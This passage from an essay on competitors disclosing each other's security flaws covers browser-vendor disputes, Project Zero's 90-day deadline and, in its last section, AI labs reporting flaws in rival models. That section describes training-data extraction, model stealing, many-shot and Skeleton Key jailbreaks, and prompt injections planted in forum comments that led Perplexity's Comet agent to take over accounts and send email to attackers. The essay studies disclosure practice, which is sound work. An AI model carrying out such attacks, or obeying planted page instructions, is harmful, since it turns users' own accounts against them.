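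Jo then examined 586 browser vulnerabilities from 2007 to 2016, measuring a vendor's effort by how long it took to release a patch. Vendors patched faster in more concentrated markets, but this benefit shrank when a vendor was very dominant. For a given number of competitors, more dominant vendors patched more slowly. This evidence suggests that a few strong competitors of similar size are best for users.

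The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. Arora and colleagues counted the vendors with one particular flaw, whether or not they sold competing products. Jo measured how users were divided across a whole market. A browser maker could invest more in security because it has only two serious competitors, and still hurry to patch a particular flaw because both of them have it too. The markets and periods also differ. Most of the browser makers' revenue comes from advertising, so when they lose a user, they lose search traffic rather than a sale. Jo's data begin four years after those of Arora and colleagues end.

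Neither study examines what happens when a competitor finds the flaw. Both treat competitors as companies that patch their own products and take each other's customers. The work on rediscovery, deadlines and public rankings applies to any finder, so a competitor that publishes a flaw should speed up the patch about as much as anyone else would. But none of these measurements can show whether competitors choose different flaws from other finders, or leave out more.

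### When competing interests bring out the truth

Work on that question is mostly theoretical. In 1986 the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that a decision-maker can sometimes rely entirely on people with a stake in the decision. If these parties compete, each will reveal the facts that the others would prefer to hide, and the decision-maker will decide as if fully informed. Three conditions have to hold. Claims must be verifiable, so that nobody gains by lying. The parties' interests must be opposed, so that whenever one wants to hide a fact, another wants to reveal it. And each relevant fact must be known to at least one party.

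Here is an invented case in which competitors' disclosures inform customers. Companies A and B sell AI assistants at the same price. An assistant without flaws would be worth $100 a year to a customer, and customers assume that neither assistant has any. But A's has a prompt injection flaw that costs the average customer $30 a year, and B's has a lesser flaw that costs $10. Both companies have tested both products and can prove what they found. B publishes A's flaw, and A publishes B's because customers would otherwise still think B's assistant was worth $100. Customers now know that A's assistant is worth $70 and B's $90, so they buy B's. They would have made the same choice if they had run every test themselves, even though neither company was trying to help them.

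Now suppose the two assistants' only flaw is one they share, and it costs a customer $40 a year. Each assistant is then worth $60 a year. Customers could instead use an older tool that costs the same and is worth $75. As long as both companies stay quiet, customers believe each assistant is worth $100, and the companies share the market. If A publishes the flaw in B's product, B can quickly demonstrate it in A's. Customers then see that both assistants are worth $60 and go back to the older tool, and A loses its whole business. So neither company publishes, and every customer is $15 a year worse off than with the older tool.

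Both companies in the second case know about the flaw and could prove it. Neither reveals it because their interests aren't opposed on this point, however fiercely they compete on others. The maker of the older tool would gladly publish the flaw, as would a third AI company whose product doesn't have it, but either would have to test the assistants first.

A suspicious customer might treat the companies' silence as bad news. That inference is sound only if the customer knows that the companies have looked for such flaws and could prove what they found. If they might not have looked, the customer can't tell what their silence means.

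Claims are often hard to verify in practice, as the antivirus disputes showed. With vulnerabilities, the condition that someone has the information is even harder to meet. A competitor won't look for a flaw if it expects the search to cost more than it would gain, so it never learns of the flaw, even when the two companies' interests are completely opposed.

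## Browser makers publish each other's flaws, 2007 to 2025

Milgrom and Roberts's argument works only if people can check what competitors say about each other. They can check a report of a single browser flaw by reproducing it, but a claim that one browser is safer than another is much harder to check because it depends on what the claimant chose to count. Browser makers have argued over such claims since at least 2007, when Microsoft compared its browser with Firefox.

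### Microsoft counts the fixes

On 30 November 2007 Jeff Jones, a security strategy director at Microsoft, published a count of the vulnerabilities fixed in Internet Explorer and Firefox since Firefox's launch three years earlier. Microsoft had fixed 87 in Internet Explorer and Mozilla had fixed 199 in Firefox, according to *Microsoft Report on IE Security Draws Mozilla Rebuttal* (Vaas, 2007). Internet Explorer had fewer at every level of severity, although the gap was smaller for the most severe flaws, which *Microsoft Says Internet Explorer More Secure Than Firefox* (TechPowerUp, 2007) puts at 54 for Internet Explorer and 75 for Firefox.

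Mozilla replied the same day in *Critical Vulnerability in Microsoft Metrics* (2007), pointing out that Jones could count only the flaws Microsoft had made public, which were those that outsiders had reported and Microsoft had fixed in a security update. Microsoft's own testers and the contractors it hired to attack its software found many more, and Microsoft fixed those quietly in service packs, the large updates it released every year or so. Mozilla developed Firefox in the open, so its count of 199 included flaws it had found itself. Mike Shaver of Mozilla added that a single Microsoft advisory could contain as many as seven fixes. He said Mozilla could easily win such a comparison if it stopped fixing and disclosing the flaws it found in-house.

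None of this makes Jones's figures wrong, and an eWeek columnist had not seen anyone dispute the accuracy of his reports (*Browser Insecurity Wars Still Rage*). But the same facts can give opposite rankings. Suppose that in one year outsiders report 20 flaws in browser A and its maker finds another 40. The maker fixes all 60 but lists only the 20 that outsiders reported, two to an entry. Outsiders report 12 flaws in browser B in the same year. Its maker finds another 28, fixes all 40 and lists each one separately.

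| What the analyst counts | Browser A | Browser B | Which looks safer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flaw that the maker fixed | 60 | 40 | B |
| Flaws that outsiders reported | 20 | 12 | B |
| Flaws that the maker listed | 20 | 40 | A |
| Entries in the maker's list | 10 | 40 | A |

Only A's maker has the figures for the top row, so an outside analyst will probably use one of the bottom two rows. Even the top row doesn't show which browser is safer, because A's maker may have found more flaws by searching harder.

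The security company Symantec had already produced a real example in September 2005, when it counted only flaws that the browser makers had confirmed and Firefox came out worse. Mozilla objected that Microsoft grouped flaws together. Partly in response, Symantec's *Internet Security Threat Report* (2006) gave two counts for the second half of 2005. Firefox had more confirmed flaws (13 to 12), but Internet Explorer had more when unconfirmed flaws were included (24 to 17). In *After flap, Symantec adjusts browser bug count* (McMillan, 2006), Symantec's Dave Cole declined to say which browser was safer.

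Mozilla preferred to measure how long users stayed exposed. It cited a Washington Post count for 2006, in which attack code for unfixed critical flaws was public on 284 days for older versions of Internet Explorer and on nine days for Firefox. This measure is closer to what users care about, but as one reader pointed out, Mozilla had also chosen the measure on which it did best. Another reader said that when Mozilla found a critical flaw in-house, it sometimes held the fix for more than two months, until the next scheduled update.

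Still, Mozilla had argued against counting flaws before Jones published his report. At the Black Hat security conference, Snyder and Shaver (2007) warned that counts give vendors a reason to group flaws together and to keep quiet about any that nobody else knows of. Mozilla said it tracked how severe flaws were, how fast it found and fixed them, and how soon users got the fix. To do well on those measures, a vendor has to do at least something useful for its users.

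### Microsoft and Google pay for comparisons

Microsoft next sponsored several tests by an outside company, NSS Labs, which later fought CrowdStrike in court. NSS measured how well browsers blocked "socially engineered malware", meaning malicious programs that criminals trick people into downloading. In August 2009, Microsoft's *Internet Explorer 8 Offers Better Protection against Socially Engineered Malware Threats* advertised an NSS result as independent, saying that Internet Explorer 8 had blocked three times as much malware as Firefox 3 and ten times as much as Chrome 2.

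Another test, which Microsoft commissioned, ran for 11 days in September 2010. Internet Explorer 9 caught 92 percent of the malicious sites within the first day, Firefox 19 percent, Chrome 4 percent and Opera none, according to eWeek's *Internet Explorer Malware Protections Ahead of Rivals, NSS Labs Contends*. Google objected that these sponsored tests covered a single danger and ignored flaws in the browsers themselves, and that nobody could verify the method. The Next Web's *Tests show that Internet Explorer is the safest browser against malware* (2010) called it unfair that NSS had tested Chrome 6 when most people were using Chrome 8. At least part of that version gap came from the delay between the test and the publicity in December.

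A year later Google paid for a comparison of its own. The security consultancy Accuvant ignored counts of flaws and lists of malicious sites. It tested how well each browser would contain an attacker who had already exploited a flaw. Much depended on the sandbox, a barrier that keeps the browser's processes away from the rest of the computer. Accuvant ranked Chrome first, Internet Explorer a close second and Firefox third, mainly because Firefox had no sandbox, as The Register (2011) reported. An attacker who took over Firefox could read, write and change whatever an ordinary user could, according to eSecurity Planet's *Which Browser is Best for Security?*

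NSS Labs criticized the study. Its technology chief, Vikram Phatak, told CIO that a vendor who pays for a test also drives its method. He said that Accuvant had ignored a Firefox defence called frame poisoning, given too little weight to frequent updates, and used no real malware. When reminded that Microsoft had paid NSS for similar work, he replied, "There's a reason why we don't do that anymore." NSS also accused Google of a campaign against Firefox. Over 11 days, Chrome's malware-blocking rate had risen from 8 to 40 percent, while the rates for Firefox and Safari, which used Google's list of dangerous sites, had fallen below 2 percent. NSS inferred that Google was keeping part of the list for itself. Google did not respond.

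Accuvant said Google had asked for a comparison without suggesting a method, and it published its tools and data so that others could repeat the work. Mozilla did not dispute that Firefox lacked a sandbox and said it was looking into one. The study had therefore found a real weakness in a competitor's product, which a count of fixes could not have done.

Microsoft's good results do not seem to have depended on its paying for the tests. gHacks' *Study finds Internet Explorer to be malware blocking king* reports that Internet Explorer also came first in a later test for which NSS said it had accepted no sponsor. NSS Labs' *Internet Explorer leads again with over 99% block rate for malicious downloads* reports that in another round, Internet Explorer 10 blocked 99.96 percent of malicious downloads and Chrome blocked 83 percent, up from 70 percent in October 2012. Internet Explorer was probably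 better at blocking malicious downloads and Chrome at containing an attack, and each company paid for a test of what its browser did well.

A sponsor may also be able to delay or withhold a result. NSS said that Accuvant had finished its study in July and that Google held the report until December. A sponsor that can shelve unfavorable tests has little need to interfere with the testers, because readers will see only the favorable results. Chrome's developers later listed the Accuvant study in Chromium's *Security Brag Sheet*.

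Google paid for two more comparisons in 2017, from the security firms X41 and Cure53. Both compared Chrome with Microsoft's Edge and Internet Explorer and found that Chrome confined its processes more tightly. According to *Two new white papers examine enterprise web browser security* (Palmer and Fife, 2017), the firms worked separately, used only public information and documented their methods so that anyone could repeat the tests. They also gave Edge credit for compiling JavaScript, the code in web pages, in a separate process. Two firms reaching similar conclusions is better evidence than one, but Google sponsored both, and they left out Firefox because they compared only the three browsers that Google described as the most popular in companies.

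### Project Zero's timetable

Project Zero, which Google founded in 2014, publishes individual flaws and the vendor's response to each. For more than ten years before that, Google's researchers had let vendors decide when to publish. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to the team's explanation of its policy, Project Zero (2019), last updated in July 2025. The team concluded that vendors needed a fixed date.

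The process starts with a private report to the vendor, containing a full technical description and a notice of the 90-day deadline. Suppose Project Zero sends a report on 1 March. Since July 2025 it has also told the public within about a week that it has reported something. It names the vendor and the product, and gives the date of the report and the date on which the deadline expires, but no technical details. What happens next depends on the vendor:

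| What the vendor does | When the details become public |
|---|---|
| Releases a fix on 20 April, day 50 | 20 May, 30 days after the fix |
| Promises a fix within 14 days of the deadline and releases it on 8 June, day 99 | 29 June, day 120 |
| Has no fix and cannot promise one within 14 days of the deadline | 30 May, day 90 |
| Refuses to fix the flaw | As soon as it refuses |

The 30 days after a fix give users time to install it. The team introduced this period in 2021 (Willis 2021). During a trial the year before, it had waited the full 90 days whether or not the vendor had already fixed the flaw, as ITPro's *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* describes. If a vendor uses any of the 14 extra days, its users lose that many of their 30. In the table, the vendor that releases its fix on 8 June leaves users only 21 days to install it before attackers can read the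 details.

If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has seven days instead. Google has made exceptions for only 10 of 2,103 reports. The longest, 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor design. Four others concerned modem chips.

The public notice of 2025 is meant for companies that build on other companies' products. A chipmaker may fix a flaw in its driver long before the phone makers that use the driver pass the fix on, a delay that Willis (2025) calls the upstream patch gap. If phone makers know that someone has reported a flaw in the driver, they can ask the chipmaker about it. Willis conceded that the notice may bring only unwelcome attention to a vendor with nobody downstream. But such vendors were by then a minority of those Project Zero reported to, and he did not want separate rules for them.

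### Publishing without a fix

The disputes are about the small share of flaws that vendors fail to fix in time. In one early case, the deadline expired two days before a vendor's monthly patches were due. Everyone knew a fix was coming, so publishing the flaw could hardly speed it up, and would expose users for two days for the sake of consistency. Project Zero responded to vendors' complaints by adding a 14-day grace period in February 2015.

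The grace period did not help when no fix was close. In early 2017 the team published a serious unfixed flaw in Microsoft's browsers, soon after publishing another unfixed Microsoft flaw. One reader at Schneier on Security defended Microsoft, saying that large companies have elaborate processes for good reasons and cannot produce patches overnight, but still thought 90 days was enough. Another wanted most flaws published immediately, because users can often protect themselves without a patch by switching software or blocking the dangerous feature. A third said that Google had extended a deadline for Microsoft the year before and that Microsoft had abused its patience. People made the same arguments about the Edge flaw of 2018, when Microsoft again needed longer than the rules allowed.

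Project Zero maintains that publishing a few unfixed flaws makes little difference to attackers. A working attack on a modern browser usually needs several flaws in a row, and the team usually publishes only one of them. The Edge flaw, for example, was no use on its own. Anyone skilled enough to find the other flaws and combine them could probably have managed without the published one. Fixes also tend to arrive soon after a missed deadline.

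That is a reasonable defence as long as the remaining work is expensive. If Sistany is right that AI models have made such expertise cheap, the defence is weaker now than when Project Zero first made it. Cheap expertise would also help attackers find the flaw themselves, which is a reason to give vendors less time. One reader of Schneier's blog argued in 2025 that attackers could use AI to work backwards from a patch to the flaw, then look for similar flaws elsewhere in the code, and that 90 days might have become too long.

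The case for any deadline also depends on how often attackers find the same flaws as researchers, a question Rescorla asked in 2004. Project Zero says only that it happens regularly enough to matter and that nobody can know for sure.

### Does Google spare its own products?

Project Zero's data allow a rough test for bias. Schoen (2022) counted 376 reports that the team made under its 90-day deadline between 2019 and 2021. Microsoft received 96 of them, Apple 85 and Google itself 60. The table gives his figures for the flaws that vendors had fixed by early 2022, with average fix times in days.

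| Vendor | Flaws fixed | Fixed by day 90 | Fixed in grace period | Fixed later | Average, 2019 | Average, 2020 | Average, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 84 | 73 | 7 | 4 | 71 | 63 | 64 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 61 | 15 | 4 | 85 | 87 | 76 |
| Google | 56 | 53 | 2 | 1 | 49 | 22 | 53 |
| Linux | 25 | 24 | 0 | 1 | 32 | 22 | 15 |
| All vendors | 346 | 294 | 34 | 18 | 67 | 54 | 52 |

Google's Project Zero sent 60 reports to Google itself, which a team meant to embarrass competitors would not have done. Among the flaws that Project Zero reported and vendors later fixed, Google's share rose from 13 percent for those reported in 2019 to 27 percent for those reported in 2021, when it was larger than either Microsoft's or Apple's.

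Google also fixed its flaws faster than Microsoft and Apple did. Project Zero could have favoured Google's developers by telling them about flaws early or giving them flaws that were easier to fix. It says that it reports to Chrome and Android through the same channels as any outside researcher, and that Google's other teams get no early look at flaws in the software they use. Outsiders cannot verify this. Chrome's frequent releases are a simpler explanation for its speed.

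Schoen's comparison of browsers favours Google more than the figures justify. Chrome users had a fix on average 30 days after the report, Firefox users after 38 days, and users of WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari, after 73 days, though only eight of the flaws were in Firefox. All three are open source, so attackers can read a fix in the public code before users receive it. Schoen criticises WebKit for a gap of 61 days between the two, but Chrome's gap was 25 days, longer than Firefox's 21, which Mozilla keeps short by holding back security fixes. Project Zero considers making a fix public usually equivalent to publishing the flaw. By that standard, Chrome's developers disclosed their own flaws more than three weeks before most users could get the fix.

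The public notices are newer and reflect less well on Google. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists 107 reports for 2026 up to 3 November: 44 to Apple, 14 to Google, 14 to Samsung and only two to Microsoft. Six flaws had passed their deadlines without a fix, five of them in Google's Pixel and Android products. Google had known about two of these five since 17 March. *Reporting Transparency 2025* includes three flaws in a product called BigWave, apparently also Google's, that took about 200 days to fix. Microsoft's slowest fix on that list took 103 days, one day inside the grace period.

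Google publishes its own failures, and its team now focuses much less on Microsoft, which received a quarter of the team's reports from 2019 to 2021. The team's reports for 2026 include five on the Linux kernel. Google has its own reasons to want those flaws fixed, since the kernel is the core of Android as well as of many other companies' products.

The 44 reports to Apple, Google's main competitor in phone software, look more like the work of a researcher who had found a weak spot than a plan to embarrass Apple. Nearly all concern the code that handles images, and Project Zero sent 14 of them on a single day in August. Schoen says that individual researchers choose almost all the team's targets. But counting Project Zero's reports can't show whether those choices lean towards competitors, because the count leaves out everything the team decided not to examine.

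### Why fix times fell

By Schoen's figures, vendors took about 80 days on average to fix flaws reported by Project Zero in 2018 and 52 days in 2021. The deadline was 90 days throughout, so it cannot easily explain the drop, unless vendors were still adapting to it. The change of rules in 2020 did not have much effect either, as Willis reported no significant shift that year in how long vendors took to develop patches.

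Part of the fall may come from a change in whose products the team examined. If each vendor's share of the reports is held at its 2019 level and only the fix times change, the average falls from 67 days in 2019 to 53 in 2021, almost exactly as it did, so the shift away from Apple and Microsoft explains very little. But only about five of those 14 days come from Apple, Microsoft, Google and Linux. The other nine or so come from the remaining vendors, whose combined average dropped from 63 days to 29. That group contains dozens of companies and projects, and the ones that received reports in 2021 were not necessarily those of 2019. Schoen warns that the samples are small and that new research targets could have produced the drop among the smaller vendors.

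Vendors were also learning from one another, and Schoen thinks release schedules explain much of the difference between them. Microsoft releases most of its patches once a month, while Chrome releases extra updates for security fixes. Isolating the deadline's effect would require fix times for similar flaws that people reported to the same vendors without a deadline. Schoen suspects that vendors handle Project Zero's reports faster than others because they trust the reports and know the team will publish. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of ones with no deadline. If Schoen is right, the deadline works, but it may also delay fixes for flaws reported by others, even if the average fix time on Project Zero's list falls.

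The team's headline figure has a similar weakness. By July 2025 vendors had fixed 95.5 percent of the 2,131 flaws on its list under the deadline, but nearly all of the improvement since February 2015 comes from the 14-day grace period that began then. Project Zero published 35 of the 204 earlier flaws, or 17 percent, without a fix, and 60 of the 1,927 later ones, or 3 percent. Vendors fixed another 238 of the later flaws during the grace period. Under the old rule, the team would have published those too, and the share without a fix would have been about 15 percent. Some vendors, however, might have finished sooner without the extra two weeks.

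There is better evidence that vendors plan around the deadline. Microsoft fixed the 2025 flaws 75 to 103 days after they were reported, several of them just before or after day 90, though its monthly update schedule explains some of that bunching. Project Zero also says that one vendor responded 40 percent faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates in response to the policy. It names neither vendor and could have picked the most favorable examples from many. Together with the earlier finding by Arora and colleagues that publication speeds up patches, this evidence makes it likely that deadlines have helped, but how much is unknown.

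A quick fix may also be a poor one. Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) found that a quarter of the zero-days detected in attacks that year were closely related to flaws that were already public. More thorough patches might have prevented them. A rushed, incomplete patch still counts as a success in the deadline statistics if the vendor releases it on time.

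### Schneier's doubt

In 2017 Schneier backed the deadline and only wondered about Google's motive. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier, 2025), he liked the extra pressure that the early notices put on vendors, but feared that they could cause needless panic because they do not indicate how severe a flaw is. He was also firmer about Google's motive, writing that the company "is not a neutral vulnerability hunting party" because it benefits when people lose confidence in competitors' products.

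Schneier is right that Google benefits from publicizing competitors' flaws, and the notices could increase that benefit, since they now name a competitor up to three months before anyone can judge whether the flaw matters. But they also name Google. Ian McKellar replied to Schneier that half of the flaws then on the list were in Google's products, and that holding Google to the same standard was critical to the team's credibility. The five overdue Google flaws of 2026 support McKellar, since a company that used the notices mainly as advertising would have left those out.

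The motive also matters less for Project Zero's reports than for the sponsored comparisons. When Google publishes a flaw in Edge, Microsoft's engineers can reproduce it, and users get a fix whatever Google's reasons for looking. Microsoft could not rebut Accuvant's ranking by trying to reproduce it, because the ranking depended on what Accuvant had chosen to test. Schneier's doubt applies most to the choice of which products to examine, which Project Zero's rules don't cover. Google could address it by publishing how much time the team spends on each company's products, including searches that find nothing.

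## AI researchers report flaws in rivals' products, 2023 to 2025

A disclosure deadline makes sense when the vendor can fix the flaw and has someone who reads the reports, as is generally true of browser makers. AI companies often can't fix the flaw and have nobody reading the reports, and the same flaw may also be in half a dozen competing models.

### How an AI flaw differs from a software bug

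Programmers can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software by rewriting the faulty lines of code. A language model has no such lines, because its behaviour comes from training on enormous amounts of text. Its developer can block a particular attack without fixing the underlying weakness. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a 2023 blog post by researchers who had attacked the model, compares this to a website filter that rejects one known malicious phrase. The filter stops that attack, but attackers can exploit the same weakness another way.

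Prompt injection is the clearest case. A model receives the user's instructions and the text of a web page as a single stream. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that after nearly three years of attempts, nobody had demonstrated a convincing way to make a model tell the two apart.

A flaw in one company's model often appears in other companies' models. Ordinary software products can also share flaws when they share code, but a vendor can check whether its product contains that code. An AI company has to try the attack on its own model, so someone has to tell it about the attack first. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that would send each report to every company concerned. Meta, for example, could subscribe to all reports about its Llama models.

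Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36 percent had no channel for reporting flaws of any kind. Only 18 percent mentioned AI risks in their policies. Of the policies that covered AI, 90 percent allowed reports of attacks that extract a model's contents, 71 percent allowed reports of prompt injection, and 27 percent allowed reports of jailbreaks.

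Having an address for reports may not help much. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, of the research non-profit MATS, emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) about a jailbreak that had got its model to give step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Adam Gleave, who runs the testing organisation FAR.AI, has contacts at most of the labs, but they still disputed how severe his findings were and decided on their own when to act on them.

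### Google's researchers and OpenAI's models

In July 2023 Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind noticed ChatGPT behaving strangely while he was working on something else. Three weeks later he and his colleagues, at Google DeepMind and several universities, realised that the output contained text from ChatGPT's training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2023) reports that they recovered more than ten thousand training examples for about $200 in fees. One output included somebody's real email address and phone number.

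The team sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August, waited 90 days, as Project Zero would have done, and published on 28 November. By then OpenAI had begun to block the kind of prompt that the paper used. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) describes how engineers at the file-storage company Dropbox got around the block in January 2024 and extracted training data from the newer GPT-4 as well. Dropbox told OpenAI on 24 January, and OpenAI extended the block within five days. Dropbox was an OpenAI customer and had features that depended on these models, so it had a reason to want the flaw fixed that a competing lab would not have had.

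The case is also relevant to Rescorla's question of how often other people find the same flaw. According to Nasr and colleagues, several independent researchers found the same trick in early August, about a month after Nasr's team, but none realised that the output was training data. If one of them had been an attacker who realised this, OpenAI's users would have been exposed before OpenAI received the report.

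Nasr and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, the attack worked on no other commercial model they had tested, but their disclosure statement does not name those models, so it does not show whether Google's were among them. Google later ran the same test on a later generation of its own models and published the results. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on those models, states that the attack made Gemini 2.5 depart from its normal behaviour about 59 percent of the time, but that only about 0.2 percent of the resulting text matched training data. The figure for ChatGPT in 2023 was above 5 percent in the worst configuration. The two measurements may not be strictly comparable, but Google seems to have had a much milder form of the weakness.

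Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that anyone with ordinary paid access could recover part of the internal structure of OpenAI's models and of Google's own PaLM-2. They extracted the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, and estimated that extracting the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000.

In December 2023, the researchers notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and some that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked on them. The team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), says that Google changed its service after the 90-day disclosure period and OpenAI did so on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited a combination of features that the attack needed, which made it more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic's models were not vulnerable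 because the company had never offered one of the required features.

This finding was commercially sensitive because AI companies hide the size of their models partly from competitors, and Google employees were measuring OpenAI's. The team asked OpenAI for permission before extracting anything. OpenAI confirmed the measurements, and the researchers deleted the data and agreed not to publish the size of GPT-3.5. One of the researchers worked at OpenAI. Someone without such contacts might have found it much harder to get permission, and without permission the work would have looked a lot like industrial espionage.

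### Jailbreaks that worked on everyone's models

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, published in April 2024, described a jailbreak that worked on Anthropic's models and those of other companies. Anthropic demonstrated it on its Claude 2.0 model. The company had briefed other developers in confidence before publication but did not say how far in advance. It expected that others would soon find the technique, if they hadn't already.

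Anthropic could not fully fix its own models. Training them to refuse such prompts only delayed the attack, and the simplest complete fix would have removed a feature that customers wanted. Screening prompts before they reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61 percent to 2 percent. A vendor that received Anthropic's report would have had the same options, with or without a deadline.

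Microsoft published two jailbreaks in 2024, first Crescendo and then Skeleton Key. According to its post on Crescendo, it told other AI companies about the jailbreak soon after discovering it, and also changed the software behind its Copilot assistants. Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* lists seven models on which Skeleton Key worked in April and May 2024, from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere. Microsoft told those companies before publishing, though it doesn't state how long before. It also updated Copilot again, evidently because it thought its own assistants were at risk, but the list includes none of its own models.

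The Skeleton Key post also recommends Microsoft's safety filters to businesses that build on its cloud service. A company that sells protection for other companies' models has a good reason to publicise a flaw that affects all of them, because the flaw gives businesses using any of those models a reason to buy the protection.

Most of these findings contradict the prediction that companies will neglect shared flaws. Google's researchers published an attack on PaLM-2, Anthropic used its own model as the example, and Microsoft had to repair Copilot twice. One likely reason is that many of the people involved publish scientific papers, and a weakness common to all language models makes a better paper than a fault in one product. Another is that the companies had at least partly protected their own products before they published. Still, these findings leave out any shared flaw that a lab found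 and kept quiet about.

### Brave tests Perplexity's browser

Perplexity, an AI search company, released a browser called Comet in July 2025, at first mainly to subscribers paying $200 a month. Comet's AI assistant can read pages, click links and act in any account the user is logged in to. Brave, another browser maker, was building a similar ability into its assistant, Leo. Brave's engineers examined Comet and a smaller product, Nanobrowser, to see how others had done it.

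Chaikin and Sahib explain in *Agentic Browser Security* that Comet did not separate the user's request from the text of the page it was summarising. An attacker could therefore plant instructions in a public forum comment, and Comet would follow them when a user asked it to summarise the discussion. In Brave's demonstration, such a comment was enough to take over the user's Perplexity account.

Artem Chaikin of Brave reported the flaw on 25 July. Perplexity acknowledged it two days later and made a first fix, but Brave found on 28 July that the fix was incomplete. On 11 August Brave gave notice that it would publish the flaw in a week. A final test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was gone, and Brave published on 20 August, 26 days after its report. Brave then tested Comet again and found that this kind of attack still worked, which meant that it had published the flaw before it was fixed.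 It reported the flaw a second time.

If 13 August counts as the date of the fix, Project Zero's rules would have kept the details private until 12 September. Users need that delay less when a product runs partly on its maker's servers, but the extra weeks might have given Brave time to notice that the fix had failed. Retesting the original attack is a fair check on an ordinary patch, but with an AI product it may show only that the vendor has blocked that one attack.

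Perplexity's head of communications said of Brave's finding, "This vulnerability is fixed," and said the two companies had worked together on the repair, according to PPC Land. Perplexity disagreed with other finders about severity. When the security firm LayerX reported a different way to extract users' data in late August, Perplexity reportedly replied that it saw no security impact and marked the reports "not applicable". In October another security company published a prompt injection attack on Comet, and Perplexity then raised its rating of the problem, according to an update to ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025). Because nobody outside Perplexity graded these flaws, finders could challenge its ratings only by publishing.

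On 21 October, Brave published Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. It describes a new flaw in Comet, which Brave had reported on 1 October, and one in a browser called Fellou, which Brave had reported on 20 August. At Opera's request, Brave withheld the details of a third flaw, in Opera's Neon browser, until later. Brave called prompt injection "a systemic challenge facing the entire category of AI-powered browsers". Willison noted that the post did not make clear whether Perplexity or Fellou had fixed the flaws. A day later, Perplexity's security team acknowledged that prompt injection was an unsolved problem across the industry.

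Brave gave Fellou 62 days before publication and Perplexity 20. Only a day after reporting the new flaw to Perplexity, Brave told the company it would publish the details. Brave may have had good reasons for the difference, since it had already been through one round of repairs with Perplexity, but it gave none. A company that sets a new timetable for each competitor invites suspicion of unfair treatment, which Project Zero's fixed deadline was meant to prevent.

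Brave was at least open about its motive. Its first post begins with Leo and ends with a promise to bring secure AI browsing to Brave's nearly 100 million users. But neither post reports a test of Leo. Willison thought Brave was open to the same criticism it was making, because nobody knew how to reliably follow its main recommendation, to keep the user's instructions separate from the page. He expected that no assistant of this kind could be made safe. Sahib replied that Brave knew of CaMeL, a research design that Willison considered credible.

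Brave risked very little by calling the whole category dangerous, because it was still developing Leo's ability to browse on a user's behalf. Perplexity lost some trust because of the warning. If Brave had already released that ability with the same weakness, it would have had much more reason to keep quiet. Companies may therefore start to neglect the flaws they share with rivals only when their own customers are exposed to them.

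In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, on his own website, Sahib lists ten articles about the work, including the one in which Willison mentions glass houses. He also writes that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its browser, Atlas, which came out on the day of the October post. If so, Brave's research improved a second competitor's product, though this is Brave's account of its own influence.

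### Trail of Bits had been there first

Perplexity already knew that Comet was vulnerable to this sort of attack. Before the launch, it had hired the security consultancy Trail of Bits, which tested Comet in April 2025. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, published on 20 February 2026, describes five working attacks. In each, a user asked for a summary of a malicious page and Comet sent the user's private email to the attacker.

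| Finder and product | Finder's relation to the vendor | Vendor learned | Public learned | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits, Comet | Hired by Perplexity | April 2025 | 20 February 2026 | About 10 months |
| Brave, Comet (first report) | Competitor | 25 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 26 days |
| Brave, Fellou | Competitor | 20 August 2025 | 21 October 2025 | 62 days |
| Brave, Comet (second report) | Competitor | 1 October 2025 | 21 October 2025 | 20 days |

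Unlike Brave, Trail of Bits was able to test Comet before its release and map how data moved between the user's computer and Perplexity's servers. Brave had to guess how Comet read text in images. Trail of Bits also explained more about why the attacks worked, said that the weaknesses were not unique to Comet, and made recommendations that apply to any company building such a product.

Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the audit had helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Yet 16 days after the launch, Brave reported a similar attack, in which a request for a summary again led Comet into the user's email. Perplexity had probably blocked the attacks that Trail of Bits showed it without removing the underlying weakness. One attack in the audit worked only because of accidental typing errors and failed when the testers corrected them, which suggests that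 a defence that stops one version of a text may well miss another.

For the public, the largest difference was timing. Perplexity made Comet free to everyone on 2 October 2025. People deciding that month whether to give it access to their email could read Brave's August post, but not the findings of the consultants who had tested the browser in April. The audit may have protected users from attacks in July without their ever hearing of it. But the public learns what a paid audit found only if the vendor agrees to publication or the contract gives the auditor the right to publish.

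LayerX and ActiveFence, which sell no competing browser, both found serious weaknesses in Comet within about seven weeks of Brave's first post. The public would probably have learned of the problem that autumn even without Brave, although Brave's post may have prompted the other two companies to look. Their findings also provide a rough check on Brave's choice of target, because they show that people with different interests thought Comet deserved the same attention.

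### Proposals for a common channel

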